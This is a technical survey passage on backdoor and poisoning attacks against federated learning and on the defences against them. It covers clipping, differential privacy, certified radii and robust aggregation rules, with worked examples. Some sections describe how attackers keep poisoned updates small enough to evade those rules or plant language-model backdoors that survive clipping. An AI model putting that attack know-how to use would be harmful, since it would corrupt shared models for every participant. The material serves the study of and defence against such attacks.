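Nearly all of the reduction in the backdoor came from fine-tuning. Each figure is based on 100 triggered inputs, so the small changes during reinforcement learning mean little. Zhan and colleagues do not explain why reinforcement learning removed so little of the backdoor. Planting the backdoor in the 30-billion-parameter model also cut the number of software problems that model solved from 101 out of 300 to 20, a drop that a developer with the clean model for comparison would notice.

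### When honest data contain the trigger

All this suggests that a backdoor should fade quickly if the trigger turns up in honest data with correct labels. In a model with two classes, let q be the probability it gives to the attacker's label on a triggered input, and z the raw score from which it computes q. One training step on that input with its correct label changes the score by about

change in z ≈ −η × q × |∇z|²

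where |∇z| is the length of the gradient of z. The correction is largest when the backdoor works best, with q near 1. If only 1% of honest examples contain the trigger, the average correction is a hundredth as large. Avoiding busy coordinates should help less here, because these examples produce gradients in the very parameters that the backdoor uses. If the honest examples happen to carry the attacker's label, they strengthen the backdoor instead.

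The situation is realistic, and *Can You Really Backdoor Federated Learning?* allowed honest participants to hold correctly labelled examples of the targeted task. Zhan and colleagues accidentally created an extreme case. When they dropped the alignment term from their method, the planted behaviour appeared on 99% of ordinary inputs, so almost any honest example could correct it. Its success rate fell to zero within the first pass through the fine-tuning data. The backdoor's gradient also opposed the honest one in that model, so it is hard to tell how much each factor contributed to the drop.

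Zhang and colleagues ran a more natural test on a word predictor. They shortened the skin-colour trigger from three words to a single common colour word, which honest Reddit users must often have typed with harmless continuations. The ordinary backdoor's lifespan fell from 78 rounds to 32, as the explanation predicts. The Neurotoxin backdoor's lifespan hardly changed, going from 123 rounds to 122, perhaps because the word was still too rare in the honest data to move the coordinates Neurotoxin uses by much. At the other extreme, a backdoor on rare natural pictures faded too slowly on CIFAR-100 for them to measure its lifespan, because the honest participants had almost no similar pictures.

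## Clipping updates and adding noise

In the Neurotoxin experiments, the server capped the length of every update, and the attackers still planted backdoors by taking part in many rounds. Clipping of this kind is probably the cheapest defence against gradient attacks. The server chooses a maximum length M and shrinks any update u that exceeds it:

clipped u = u / max(1, |u| / M)

Here |u| is the length of the update u, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. Clipping leaves an update unchanged if its length is at most M, and otherwise scales it down to length M without changing its direction.

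In the example with ten participants, a limit of 0.2 cuts the malicious update from 9.1 to 0.2, and the average becomes (0.90 + 0.2) / 10 = 0.11, close to the honest average of 0.10. If the attacker sends −10.9 to reverse the step, the server cuts that to −0.2, and the average is 0.07, which still moves the model in the right direction. The limit doesn't change the honest updates here because none exceeds 0.14. When data is uneven across participants, a limit low enough to restrain attackers may also shrink honest updates from those with unusual data.

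The server could discard updates that exceed the length limit instead of clipping them. Sun, Kairouz and colleagues point out in *Can You Really Backdoor Federated Learning?* that this makes no difference against an attacker who knows the limit, because such an attacker never exceeds it.

### Clipping the average

Developers also clip gradients when nobody is attacking. An unusual batch of examples can produce a huge gradient that disrupts training, so many training programs cap the gradient's length after averaging over the batch. This does little against a malicious participant. In the example, an update of −10.9 makes the average −1.0, and a cap of 0.2 on the average turns that into −0.2, a step of ordinary length that still goes in the wrong direction.

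The server therefore has to clip each participant's update before averaging, and it has to do this itself because a malicious participant can skip any clipping in its own software. With secure aggregation, the server sees only the sum of the updates, so it can't clip them individually. Participants could attach a cryptographic proof that their update is short enough, but in 2019 Sun and colleagues described efficient proofs of this kind as an open research problem.

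Other rules limit length by clipping each update's distance from a running reference instead of from zero. The developers of Covenant-72B, a language model trained over the internet, scaled updates by their median length.

### How small pulls add up

Suppose 1% of the participants are malicious, the limit is 1, and the server adds the whole average to the model (a server step of 1). The attackers can then contribute at most 0.01 × 1 = 0.01 to each round's average. If they push in the same direction for 1,000 rounds, their total pull can reach 10, ten times the longest update the server accepts. In general, the maximum is

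total pull = malicious share × M × server step × number of rounds

How far the model moves depends on the honest participants. If the movement makes the model worse on their data, their gradients point back towards where it was, usually more strongly the further it has moved. Suppose honest updates undo a tenth of the total distance each round. The model then stops moving at a distance of 0.1, where the honest updates cancel the 0.01 the attackers add each round. If honest updates undo only a thousandth of the distance each round, the model moves 6.3 in 1,000 rounds. If the honest loss doesn't change in that direction, the model moves the full 10.

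This gives an attacker planting a backdoor an advantage over one trying to ruin the model. Honest gradients normally counteract updates that raise the loss on everyone's data, but a backdoor can use directions that hardly matter for honest data. Neurotoxin searches for such directions.

### Clipping with a little noise

Sun and colleagues tested clipping on digits handwritten by 3,383 people. The server picked 30 of these people per round, and in the main test one attacker took part in every round. The attacker wanted the model to classify certain writers' 7s as 1s. It knew the clipping limit and trained its model so that the update would stay within that limit even after scaling.

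In most rounds, 90% of honest updates had a length below 2. Limiting updates to a length of 3 stopped the attack with almost no effect on ordinary accuracy, but a limit of 5 did not stop it. When the server kept the limit of 5 and also added a little random noise to every parameter, the backdoor became less successful, again without much harm to accuracy. A plausible reason is that honest training corrects the harm noise does to ordinary predictions, while the harm to the backdoor goes uncorrected.

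The attack was also less successful when malicious participants made up less than 1% of the total, even without clipping. Sun and colleagues offered no general method for choosing the clipping limit or the amount of noise, and they warned that an attacker who planned over several rounds might do better than the one they tested.

Later results vary a lot by task. In *Local and Central Differential Privacy for Robustness and Privacy in Federated Learning* (2020), clipping cut a backdoor's success rate on CIFAR-10 images from 90% to 26% without affecting ordinary accuracy. On word prediction with Reddit comments, three backdoors still worked 60% to 70% of the time after clipping. Adding noise at the same clipping limit lowered two of them by about five percentage points. On tweets from Sentiment140, noise lowered the success rate from about 43% to 35%.

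Clipping does even less against a backdoor that needs only a small update. *Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning by Rare Embeddings and Gradient Ensembling* (2022) describes an attack on language models that changes only the embeddings of rare words (the lists of numbers the model uses to represent them). With the clipping limit set to preserve ordinary accuracy, the backdoor ended up almost as successful as without clipping. It still worked about 75% of the time when the added noise was strong enough to noticeably harm performance on the normal task.

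### Differential privacy

Sun and colleagues chose their noise by trial. Differential privacy instead sets it so that the server can prove a limit on any one participant's influence. For every possible set of final models, such as all those that contain a certain backdoor, the guarantee is

P(with the participant) ≤ e^ε × P(without the participant) + δ

P is the probability that training produces a model in that set. A smaller ε gives a stronger guarantee, and δ is a very small allowance for failure. If a model would have a certain flaw 1% of the time without the attacker, then, ignoring δ, one attacker can raise that to at most about 1.65% when ε is 0.5 and about 20% when ε is 3.

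The guarantee holds against any update the participant might send, as long as the server does the clipping and adds the noise. It weakens quickly when attackers cooperate, because ε grows in proportion to their number. With ten attackers, an ε of 0.5 becomes 5, so they could multiply the probability of a flaw by up to e⁵, or about 148. For a flaw that would have a 1% probability without them, the upper limit is then above 100%, so the guarantee no longer restricts that probability.

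The noise has to hide the largest contribution one participant can make. If each update is clipped to a maximum size M, that contribution to an average over n participants is about M/n, so rounds with more participants need less noise. Too much noise obscures what the model should learn, while a very low clipping limit discards much of the honest participants' updates.

Bagdasaryan and colleagues tried this form of training on their word predictor. The backdoor still worked when the attacker controlled at least 5% of a round's participants, or 50 out of 1,000. Clipping limits and noise levels that stopped it also greatly reduced accuracy on the normal task. Clipping weakened the backdoor more than noise did, because the backdoored model lay far from the shared one.

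Participants can also add the noise themselves before sending their updates, which is called local differential privacy. In the 2020 comparison, this cut the success rates of the three Reddit backdoors to between 43% and 55%, lower than with clipping and a little noise. However, in another test from the same comparison, it reduced ordinary accuracy to 62%, much lower than with the simpler defences.

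A differential privacy guarantee may also cover a single training example instead of a whole participant. In *When Does Trust Help?* (2026), Tusar and Sazid trained network intrusion detectors with ten participants, up to two of them malicious, and clipped the gradient of each example. Strengthening the guarantee from an ε of 16.5 to 0.32 lowered the detector's average score across traffic types only from 0.654 to 0.623, while the backdoor's success rate fell from 90% to 73%. Limiting the influence of each example does little when a malicious participant holds many poisoned examples. Tusar and Sazid also criticise earlier work that clipped the average gradient of each batch and called the result differential privacy.

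### Certified bounds

Differential privacy limits how the probabilities of different final models can change. A certificate guarantees that the model's answer to a particular input is the same as it would have been without tampering during training, as long as the tampering stayed below a certain size. *CRFL* (Xie, Chen and colleagues, 2021) gave the first general method for certifying federated models against backdoors.

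Their server averages the updates as usual, then clips the length of the whole model rather than each update, and adds noise to every parameter. After training, it makes 1,000 noisy copies of the final model and takes a majority vote of their predictions for each input. A clear majority suggests that a slightly different model would have given the same answer. From the vote, the server calculates a certified radius, the largest change to the poisoned training examples that could not have altered the result.

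If all R attackers behave alike, the formula of Xie and colleagues simplifies to

radius = σ × √(K / 2D) / (R × L × s)

- σ is the noise in the round of the attack.
- K grows with the margin of the vote. If p is the share of votes for the winning answer and q the share for the runner-up, K is −ln(1 − (√p − √q)²), with a safety margin on both shares because 1,000 copies are only a sample.
- L measures how strongly a gradient reacts to a change in the training example.
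- s is the strength of each attack: the attacker's weight in the average times its scaling factor, its number of local steps, its learning rate and the share of its examples that it poisoned.
- D starts at 1 and shrinks with every clean round after the attack.

Doubling the number of attackers therefore halves the radius, as does doubling the scaling factor. In theory, D approaches zero as clean training continues indefinitely, so the radius grows without limit. In the experiments, more rounds did not increase the largest radius, because each round multiplied D by a number extremely close to 1. If the limit on the model's length were only twice σ, 100 clean rounds would make the radius about ten times larger. But in a model with many parameters, noise that strong would be far longer than the model.

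The proof assumes that all attackers strike once, in the same round, with updates that they compute from altered examples and multiply by a fixed factor. A real attacker could break these assumptions, and the guarantee does not cover a gradient attacker who sends an arbitrary vector. The proof also assumes that the loss is convex, meaning that it has a single valley with no separate low points. This is true of the logistic regression that Xie and colleagues tested, but not of neural networks in general.

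The method can also reduce accuracy. *Back to the Drawing Board* (Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues, 2021) lists an accuracy of 64.1% for CRFL and 86.6% for plain averaging on CIFAR-10 with 1,000 participants. *On the Vulnerability of Backdoor Defenses for Federated Learning* (2023) reports that, under attack, CRFL stopped the backdoor when there was enough noise for the radius to cover the trigger, but lost a great deal of accuracy. Later methods have improved on CRFL. In a test with 20 participants, three of them malicious, *A Whole-Process Certifiably Robust Aggregation Method Against Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning* (2024) reports a radius of 4.5 and an accuracy of 77% for its own method, compared with 0.15 and 72% for CRFL.

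### Gradient shaping against poisoned data

Clipping and noise can also help when the attacker alters the training data but every gradient is computed correctly. Hong, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2020), in *On the Effectiveness of Mitigating Data Poisoning Attacks with Gradient Shaping*, observed that poisoned examples tend to produce gradients that are larger than those from clean examples and point in different directions. They therefore used the standard algorithm for differential privacy, which clips each example's gradient and adds noise. They chose its settings for robustness, even where the privacy guarantee was meaningless. They call the general idea gradient shaping.

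Clipping worked well against an attacker who added one altered example during retraining to make the model misclassify a chosen input. On Purchase-100, a set of shopping records, clipping cut the attack's success rate from 47% to 9%, and the model lost less than a tenth of its accuracy. On CIFAR-10, the rate fell from 50% to 21%, but the model lost almost half its accuracy. Combining clipping with noise gave about the same protection with a 15% loss of accuracy.

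An attacker can make up for clipping by using several poisoned examples. On the shopping records, the attack still succeeded at least 94% of the time under every clipping limit that Hong and colleagues tried, although the attacker needed 5.4 poisoned examples on average instead of 1.1. Similarly, clipping limits each participant's influence on the model, but several participants can combine theirs. Noise strong enough to bring the attack's success rate down to 7% also reduced the model's accuracy by three quarters. Hong and colleagues explain that gradients from clean examples shrink as the model learns, while the noise stays the same size.

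Clipping gave mixed results against attacks meant to damage the whole model. When the attacker added examples with random wrong labels, equal to 40% of the clean data, clipping reduced the relative loss of accuracy from 2.8% to 1.1%. Clipping did not help against a stronger attack that used many copies of a few carefully chosen examples, and a tight clipping limit made the damage worse.

### How many participants can an attacker control?

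Much of the case for clipping depends on how many malicious participants the server has to expect. Shejwalkar and colleagues argue that researchers have assumed far too many. At the time, researchers often tested attackers who controlled 20% to 50% of the participants. Google's Gboard, a phone keyboard trained by federated learning, had about a billion installations, so an attacker would have to control 250 million phones to reach even 25%.

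They estimate that an attacker could realistically control at most 0.1% of participants for data poisoning and 0.01% for gradient attacks, which require full control of a device. The attacker would have to buy phones at about $25 each, rent a network of hijacked phones or build such a network, then avoid detection and keep up with changes in the app. Someone with that much access could make money more directly through bank fraud or ransomware. An insider at the app's developer could perhaps control 10% or more of participants, but would probably control the server as well.

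With these shares, plain averaging reached the following accuracies:

| Dataset | No attack | Data poisoning, 0.1% | Gradient attack, 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|
| FEMNIST (handwritten characters) | 83.4% | 81.4% | 73.4% |
| CIFAR-10 (small pictures) | 86.6% | 85.1% | 82.9% |
| Purchase (shopping records) | 85.4% | 85.3% | 76.4% |

The paper is inconsistent about FEMNIST. Elsewhere, it puts the loss at about two percentage points for gradient attacks and five for data poisoning.

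With clipping, accuracy fell by less than one point at these shares, and in most cases also when 1% of participants were malicious. More elaborate rules did no better, though they required much more computation on the server. Shejwalkar and colleagues also tested whether damage accumulates slowly by running the strongest gradient attacks for 5,000 rounds with 0.1% malicious participants. Accuracy fell by less than five points with clipping and not at all with two robust aggregation rules, so those rules may still be worth the extra computation in very long training.

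The evidence for clipping is stronger than the evidence for plain averaging. Shejwalkar and colleagues scored each run by the model's highest accuracy, and they acknowledge that under plain averaging, the first malicious update the server accepts can stop all further learning. The figures in the table may therefore largely reflect how far training had come before that happened. On FEMNIST, the server picked 50 participants in each of 500 rounds, so with a malicious share of 0.01% it would pick an attacker an average of 2.5 times during training. In *MPAF*, Cao and Gong (2022) object that security is about the worst case, in which the server picks an attacker near the end of training.

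The argument also concerns attacks that lower overall accuracy, and a backdoor may need fewer attackers. Under plain averaging, about 0.01% of Reddit users were enough for Bagdasaryan and colleagues' backdoor. Clipping would make such a backdoor harder to plant, but the accuracy results from Shejwalkar and colleagues don't show how much harder.

The other main reply is that attackers don't need to hijack any phones. Cao and Gong point out that one computer can run many simulated phones, each posing as a participant. *Model Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning via Multi-Round Consistency* (2024) makes the same assumption. These fake participants have no real data, so Cao and Gong had them push the shared model towards one fixed model with random parameters in every round. The pushes add up because their direction stays consistent. Two simpler attacks, whose pushes may have cancelled out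 between rounds, did much less damage against robust aggregation.

Adding ten fake participants to 1,000 genuine ones reduced a model trained with plain averaging to random guessing. Cao and Gong then tested 100 fake participants against clipping combined with the trimmed mean, a rule that drops the highest and lowest values for each parameter. On Fashion-MNIST, accuracy was 85% without an attack or clipping. Under attack, it was at most 68%, whatever clipping limit the server used. Lower limits restrained the fake participants more but also shrank the honest updates.

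In the earlier formula, raising the malicious share from 0.01% to 10% increases the maximum pull over 1,000 rounds from 0.1 to 100. Shejwalkar and colleagues assume that operators already block fake accounts, and say that a company with millions of them should fix its identity checks before it deploys federated learning. Mozaffari, Choudhary and Houmansadr (2024), in *Fake or Compromised?*, accept this assumption for Gboard and Apple's Siri, but consider large numbers of fake participants plausible in applications built on third-party software. They also describe a mixed attack, in which an attacker hijacks a few real devices and uses their data to generate realistic data for many fake ones.

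The realistic share of malicious participants therefore depends on how hard it is to join and how large the group is. In a group of ten hospitals, a single malicious one makes up 10%. For such groups, Shejwalkar and colleagues rely on contracts and professional security instead of a low malicious share.

Researchers still disagree about what share of participants an attacker could realistically control. Chen and colleagues agree that many tests exaggerate the danger. They calculate that if a server picks ten of 100 participants at random, an attacker needs to control at least 71 to have a 99% chance of getting four or more into a round. Yet they consider 1% to 10% realistic, which is at least 100 times the share that Shejwalkar and colleagues allow for gradient attacks. *XFED* (2026) tests shares from 1% to 30%, including in a simulation with 10,000 participants, where 30% means 3,000 malicious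 devices.

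## Aggregation rules that tolerate malicious participants

Clipping limits the length of each update, but the server still averages them all. A robust aggregation rule replaces the average, so that a few malicious updates should have little effect even without a length limit. Blanchard and colleagues proved that no sum with fixed weights is robust, so robust rules sort the updates, measure the distances between them or look for a group of similar updates. These rules matter most when there are few participants, because even one malicious participant is then a larger share of the total than the shares at which Shejwalkar and colleagues found clipping sufficient.

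### Median and trimmed mean

Yin, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning*, analysed two simple rules that treat every parameter separately. For the coordinate-wise median, the server sorts the n values it received for one parameter and takes the middle one, or the average of the two middle ones if n is even. It then does the same for the next parameter. For the trimmed mean, it drops the k largest and k smallest values and averages the rest:

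trimmed mean = (sum of the remaining values) / (n − 2k)

In the example with ten participants, the nine honest updates run from 0.06 to 0.14 and the malicious one is 9.1. The two middle values are 0.10 and 0.11, so the median is 0.105. Trimming one value at each end removes 0.06 and 9.1. The other eight add up to 0.84, so the trimmed mean is also 0.105, while the plain average is 1.0.

The malicious participant could have sent nine million instead, and both results would have been the same. It still has a little influence because its value takes up a place in the sorted order. Any value above 0.14 moves both results to 0.105, and any value below 0.06 moves them to 0.095, but it can't push them any further.

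The trimmed mean works only if k, the number of values removed at each end, is large enough. Suppose the participant that sent 0.14 is also malicious and sends 9.1 instead. Trimming one value at each end then leaves one malicious value in, and the result is (0.70 + 9.1) / 8 = 1.225, while the median stays at 0.105. Unlike the median, the trimmed mean requires the server to choose k, which is difficult when it picks participants at random. If 10% of a large population is malicious, a group of ten contains one malicious participant on average, but about 26% of groups contain two or more.

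### Geometric median

Treating parameters separately can discard changes that the participants want. Suppose three honest participants each ask for a change in a different parameter and send (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1). The median of every coordinate is 0, so the model doesn't move at all, although the average is (⅓, ⅓, ⅓). The geometric median treats each update as a whole:

geometric median = the vector v that minimises |v − u₁| + |v − u₂| + … + |v − uₙ|

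Here u₁ to uₙ are the updates. For the three participants, the geometric median is (⅓, ⅓, ⅓), the same as the average. The two differ when one update lies far from the others. The average minimises the sum of the squared distances, so an update ten times as far away pulls it ten times as hard. Every update pulls the geometric median equally hard, whatever its distance.

The geometric median has no simple formula, so the server approaches it in steps. It can start from the average, measure the distance from there to each update, and average again with each update weighted by one divided by its distance. In the example with ten participants, the plain average of 1.0 is about 0.9 away from the honest updates and 8.1 away from the malicious one, so each honest update gets about nine times as much weight. The next two estimates are 0.21 and 0.118. Further steps bring the estimate towards the range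 from 0.10 to 0.11, where every point has the same total distance to the ten updates.

### Krum and Multi-Krum

Krum returns one of the updates that the server received. Blanchard and colleagues first considered choosing the update with the smallest sum of squared distances to all the others. That rule withstands one attacker but not two. Suppose eight honest participants each send about 0.10, one attacker sends 90, and a second attacker sends 10.09, the average of all ten updates. The average has the smallest sum of squared distances to the ten updates, so the server picks the second attacker's update.

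Krum avoids this by ignoring distant updates:

1. The server computes the squared distance between every pair of updates.
2. For each update, it adds up the n − f − 2 smallest of these distances, which gives the update's score.
3. It returns the update with the lowest score. In a tie, it takes the participant with the lowest identification number.

With ten participants and f set to 1, each update's score covers its seven nearest neighbours. The updates 0.09, 0.10 and 0.11 all score 0.0044, while the malicious update scores about 566, so Krum returns one of those three values, depending on how the server numbered the participants.

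Selecting a single update discards the work of all the other participants. Multi-Krum instead averages the m updates with the lowest scores. With m = 9, the result in the example is 0.10, the same as the honest average. Blanchard and colleagues described a version that repeats the Krum selection m times, and left open whether the server could safely compute the scores only once. Practitioners came to prefer Multi-Krum anyway. Bareilles, Bouaziz and colleagues (2026), in *Byzantine Machine Learning*, gave the first proof that the version that computes the scores once is robust, meaning that the spread of the honest updates limits how far the result can be from their average. The proof allows any f below n/2 and any m up to n − f, and the limit is tightest when m = n − f.

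### Mixing neighbours

In nearest-neighbour mixing, the server replaces each update with the average of the n − f updates closest to it, including itself, and then applies a robust rule such as the median or Krum to the results.

In the example, every honest update becomes 0.10, the average of the nine honest updates, because those are the nine nearest to it, including itself. The malicious 9.1 becomes 1.10, the average of itself and its eight nearest neighbours. The median of the ten mixed updates is then 0.10.

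Mixing also makes honest updates more alike when they start out far apart, because any two groups of n − f updates have at least n − 2f members in common. With 17 participants and four attackers, each mixed update averages 13 originals, and any two mixed updates share at least nine of them.

*Fixing by Mixing* (Allouah, Gupta and colleagues, 2023) tested these numbers on handwritten digits divided very unevenly among the participants. The table shows the highest accuracy reached during training under the worst of five attacks. Without attackers, plain averaging reached 98%.

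| Rule | On its own | After mixing |
|---|---|---|
| Krum | 10% | 70% |
| Coordinate-wise median | 19% | 75% |
| Trimmed mean | 27% | 79% |
| Geometric median | 58% | 75% |

Mixing did not help in every case. Under one of the attacks, the geometric median reached 92% on its own and 81% after mixing.

### SMEA

SMEA, short for "smallest maximum eigenvalue averaging", comes from Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues (2023), in *On the Privacy-Robustness-Utility Trilemma in Distributed Learning*. The server considers every possible group of n − f updates. For each group, it finds the direction in which the members disagree most and computes the variance along that direction:

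variance along v = average of (v · (uᵢ − ū))²

Here v is a vector of length 1 and ū is the average of the group. The server averages the group whose largest variance is smallest. In the ten-participant example, there are ten possible groups of nine, and the one without the malicious update varies least, so SMEA returns 0.10.

Looking at the worst direction helps because honest updates may differ a little in each of millions of directions, which makes their total variance large. Attackers who all push in one direction may add little to that total, but they increase the variance along that direction by a much larger proportion.

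The number of groups makes SMEA impractical for large n. With 100 participants, ten of them malicious, there are about 17 trillion groups. Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues leave versions that need less computation to future work.

### Computing cost

The last column shows how the number of calculations grows with n, f and the number of parameters, d.

| Rule | Result in the example | Computing cost |
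|---|---|---|
| Coordinate-wise median | 0.105 | n × d |
| Trimmed mean, one dropped at each end | 0.105 | n × log n × d |
| Geometric median | between 0.10 and 0.11 | n × d + d/ε², where ε is the permitted error |
| Krum | 0.09, 0.10 or 0.11 | n² × d |
| Multi-Krum, averaging nine | 0.10 | n² × d |
| Mixing, then median | 0.10 | n² × d |
| SMEA | 0.10 | number of groups × d³ |

Krum's computation grows with the square of the number of participants, but this matters only when there are many of them. *SpectralKrum* (Tripathi, Sharma and colleagues, 2025) timed several rules on a small network with ten participants per round. Krum took 7 milliseconds per round, Multi-Krum 8, the coordinate-wise median 29, the geometric median 76 and the trimmed mean 406. At this scale, a rule's implementation evidently affects its running time more than its theoretical complexity does.

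### What Blanchard and Yin proved

Blanchard and colleagues proved that Krum works if 2f + 2 < n, which allows at most three attackers among ten participants. They assumed that honest updates are independent random estimates of the same true gradient g, with no systematic error. The noise in these estimates must also be small:

η × σ < |g|, where η² = 2 × (n − f + [f(n − f − 2) + f²(n − f − 1)] / (n − 2f − 2))

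Here σ is the typical distance between an honest update and the true gradient g. Under these conditions, Krum's output on average points less than 90 degrees away from g, so a small enough step should lower the loss.

For ten participants, η is about 4.8 with one attacker and 9.1 with three, which makes the condition hard to meet. In the example, σ is about 0.026, and 4.8 × 0.026 is about 0.12. This exceeds the honest average of 0.10, so the proof does not cover this case, although Krum returns a good answer. Participants can reduce the noise by using larger batches, and quadrupling the batch size halves it.

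The same condition limits how far training can get. As the model improves, the true gradient shrinks, but the noise may not. With further conditions on the loss and the learning rate, Blanchard and colleagues proved that training reaches an "almost flat" region, where the gradient's length is at most η × σ. There, attackers can use the noise in honest participants' gradients to bias Krum's choice.

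Yin and colleagues asked how close the final model comes to the best possible one when each participant holds s examples. Leaving out constants and the number of parameters, they proved these limits on the error:

median: (f/n)/√s + 1/√(ns) + 1/s

trimmed mean: (f/n)/√s + 1/√(ns)

The first term comes from the attackers. The second is present even without an attack, because the participants' data are only a sample. Suppose ten of 100 participants are malicious. If each participant holds 10,000 examples, the first two terms are both 0.001 and the median's extra term is only 0.0001. With 100 examples each, all three terms are 0.01, so the trimmed mean has a clearer advantage when participants hold little data.

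These limits apply to strongly convex losses, which curve upwards in every direction from a single lowest point. Yin and colleagues also proved that no method can, in general, achieve a smaller error than the first two terms. For losses with many valleys, such as those of neural networks, they prove only that training passes through a point where the gradient is about as small as the error in the formula.

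They assumed that all honest data come from the same source and that extreme gradients are rare. The trimmed mean needs a stricter version of the second assumption, and it also needs k to be at least f. *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with Optimal Statistical Rates and Privacy Guarantees* (2022) points out that both rules depend heavily on the assumption about extremes. If honest gradients are known only to have limited variance in every direction, the error of both rules can grow with the square root of the number of parameters, which is a factor of 1,000 for a million parameters.

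Yin and colleagues also ran a fairly mild test on handwritten digits. They divided the data at random among 40 machines and reversed the labels on two of them, so that 0 became 9 and 1 became 8. With a simple classifier, the attack cut accuracy under plain averaging from 88.0% to 76.8%, while the median still reached 87.2% and the trimmed mean 86.9%.

### Why no rule works once half are malicious

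Suppose five of ten participants send +1 and the other five send −1. The right answer is +1 if the first five are honest and −1 if the other five are. The server receives the same ten numbers in both cases, so any rule must give the same answer, which is wrong by at least 1 in at least one case. If the values are +1,000,000 and −1,000,000 instead, this minimum error is a million times larger, even though the honest participants agree perfectly.

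With six honest participants and four attackers, the argument no longer works. If the honest participants all send the same update, the server receives at least six copies of it, and four attackers can't send six copies of any other update. Later papers usually credit this limit to *Approximate Byzantine Fault-Tolerance in Distributed Optimization* (Liu, Gupta and Vaidya, 2021).

The limit applies to the participants in each round. If 30% of a large population is malicious and the server picks ten participants at random, attackers make up at least half the group in about 15% of rounds. They exceed Krum's limit of three in about 35% of rounds.

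A server with extra information can sometimes tell which of two equally large groups of participants is honest. FLTrust, for example, compares each update with one that the server computes from its own trusted data.

### What unusual honest participants lose

Robust rules can do harm even when nobody attacks. Suppose ten hospitals train a model to read chest X-rays. Seven treat mostly adults and three treat only children. The model already reads adult X-rays well, so for a parameter that matters only for children, the seven hospitals send 0 and the three children's hospitals send 1.

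A plain average gives 0.30, so the model starts to learn about children. Trimming one value at each end gives 0.25, but trimming three at each end gives 0. The median, the geometric median and Krum also return 0, as do SMEA and Multi-Krum if the server is set to tolerate three attackers and averages seven updates. Mixing lowers the children's hospitals' updates from 1 to 0.43 and leaves the other seven at 0, so the median of the mixed updates is still 0. Because the parameter hasn't changed, all ten hospitals send the same values in the next round, and the model never learns from the children's hospitals.

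A better rule can't simply fix this, because if the three hospitals were malicious, the server would receive exactly the same numbers, and returning 0 would be correct. *Byzantine Multi-Agent Optimization* (2015) proved an upper limit on how many honest participants' losses can have a real influence on the result when some participants may be malicious. Liu, Gupta and Vaidya cite a related result that the server can find the exact best model for the honest participants only if their data are redundant. Roughly, this means that smaller groups of them would lead to the same model. The children's hospitals break this condition because nobody else has their data.

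Very small differences can determine which updates Multi-Krum discards. In an example from a proof by Bareilles and colleagues, two of ten participants send −1, six send 0 and two send 0.99, so the average is almost exactly zero. If Multi-Krum is set to tolerate two attackers and average eight updates, it drops the two at −1, because they are slightly further from the rest, and returns about 0.25. This can happen even if all ten participants are honest.

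Attackers can also make an aggregation rule discard honest participants. *Tight Stability Bounds for Robust Distributed Learning* (Boudou, Le Bars and colleagues, 2026) considers a case where honest participants are split evenly between two opposite values. If at least a third of all participants are malicious, they can choose updates that make SMEA drop one honest half entirely.

The experiments by Tripathi and colleagues show how much accuracy can depend on the rule when nobody attacks. They divided the CIFAR-10 pictures among 100 participants so unevenly that some had only a few of the ten classes, and the server picked ten participants per round. Accuracy averaged over the whole of training was:

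| Rule | Accuracy without an attack |
|---|---|
| Geometric median | 57.8% |
| Trimmed mean | 55.2% |
| Multi-Krum | 51.7% |
| Coordinate-wise median | 48.0% |
| Krum | 26.8% |

They give no figure for plain averaging, so the table compares only robust rules. Krum's accuracy stayed between 26.4% and 27.8% under six attacks, so the attacks had little to do with its poor results. Those probably came from following one participant's unrepresentative data in each round. The accuracy figures are averages over all classes, so they don't show how much worse the model became for participants with rare data.

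Dang and colleagues regard mixing as a partial remedy for uneven data. Mixing gives unusual updates some weight in the mixed versions, but the rule applied next may still favour the majority over them, as the hospital example shows.

### SpectralKrum

Tripathi and colleagues designed SpectralKrum for uneven data of this kind. They start from the observation that successive changes to a shared model tend to lie mostly in a small number of directions, even when individual honest updates differ widely. The server uses these directions as follows:

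1. It keeps the last 50 aggregated updates, sets aside the longest and shortest, and finds the main directions in which the others vary.
2. It describes each new update by its position along those directions, which reduces thousands of numbers to a few dozen.
3. It applies Krum's scoring to these short descriptions and selects several updates.
4. It measures how much of each selected update lies outside the main directions, rejects those with unusually large remainders, and averages the rest.

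In the first few rounds, before the server has enough history, it uses the coordinate-wise median.

Tripathi and colleagues report that SpectralKrum does not reliably stop attacks whose updates stay within the usual directions. When two malicious participants trained on wrong labels, SpectralKrum averaged 39.0% accuracy and the geometric median averaged 57.1%. Against an attack designed to evade this kind of check, SpectralKrum averaged 49.7% and the geometric median 39.6%, but ordinary Multi-Krum reached 51.0%. Without an attack, SpectralKrum averaged 44.5%, well below several simpler rules. It was also the slowest rule they timed, at 1.3 seconds per round.

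Backdoors are even harder to defend against, because the attacker's update comes from ordinary training on slightly altered data and can look much like an honest participant's. Tripathi and colleagues conclude that no rule that examines only the updates can fully stop a well-made backdoor, and they suggest also checking the model's internal responses to inputs.

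## Malicious updates that look like ordinary ones

Robust rules easily discard a malicious update of 9.1 when every honest one lies between 0.06 and 0.14. They have more trouble when an attacker keeps a harmful change within the ordinary differences between honest updates. Between 2018 and 2021, several groups worked out how large such a change can be and how much damage it does.

### Shifts measured in standard deviations

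Baruch, Baruch and Goldberg (2019), in *A Little Is Enough*, had all malicious participants send the same vector. For each parameter, they send

malicious value = μ + z × σ

where μ is the average of the honest values for that parameter and σ is their standard deviation, which measures how far they typically lie from the average. The number z sets the size of the shift, which can equally well go downwards.

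To choose z, Baruch and colleagues worked out when the malicious value becomes the median. If 24 of 50 participants are malicious, they are two short of a majority of 26, so two honest participants must happen to send something even more extreme. In general, the attacker needs

s = ⌊n/2 + 1⌋ − f

such participants, where the brackets mean rounding down. The remaining honest values can lie on the other side of the malicious one. If honest values follow a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, the largest z is given by

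Φ(z) = (n − f − s) / (n − f)

Here Φ(z) is the share of the distribution that lies below μ + zσ. If 24 of 50 participants are malicious, Φ(z) is 24/26, or about 92%, so z is about 1.43. A reviewer wrote the formula in this form on the NeurIPS page for *A Little Is Enough* (2019). The first version of the paper divided by all 50 participants instead of the 26 honest ones, which gave a z of 1.75.

If two honest values lie above the 24 identical malicious ones, these 26 values fill the top 26 of the 50 places. Both middle values are then malicious, and the median moves by 1.43 standard deviations. A trimmed mean that drops 24 values at each end keeps the same two values and moves just as far. The plain average moves by 24/50 × 1.43, or about 0.69 standard deviations.

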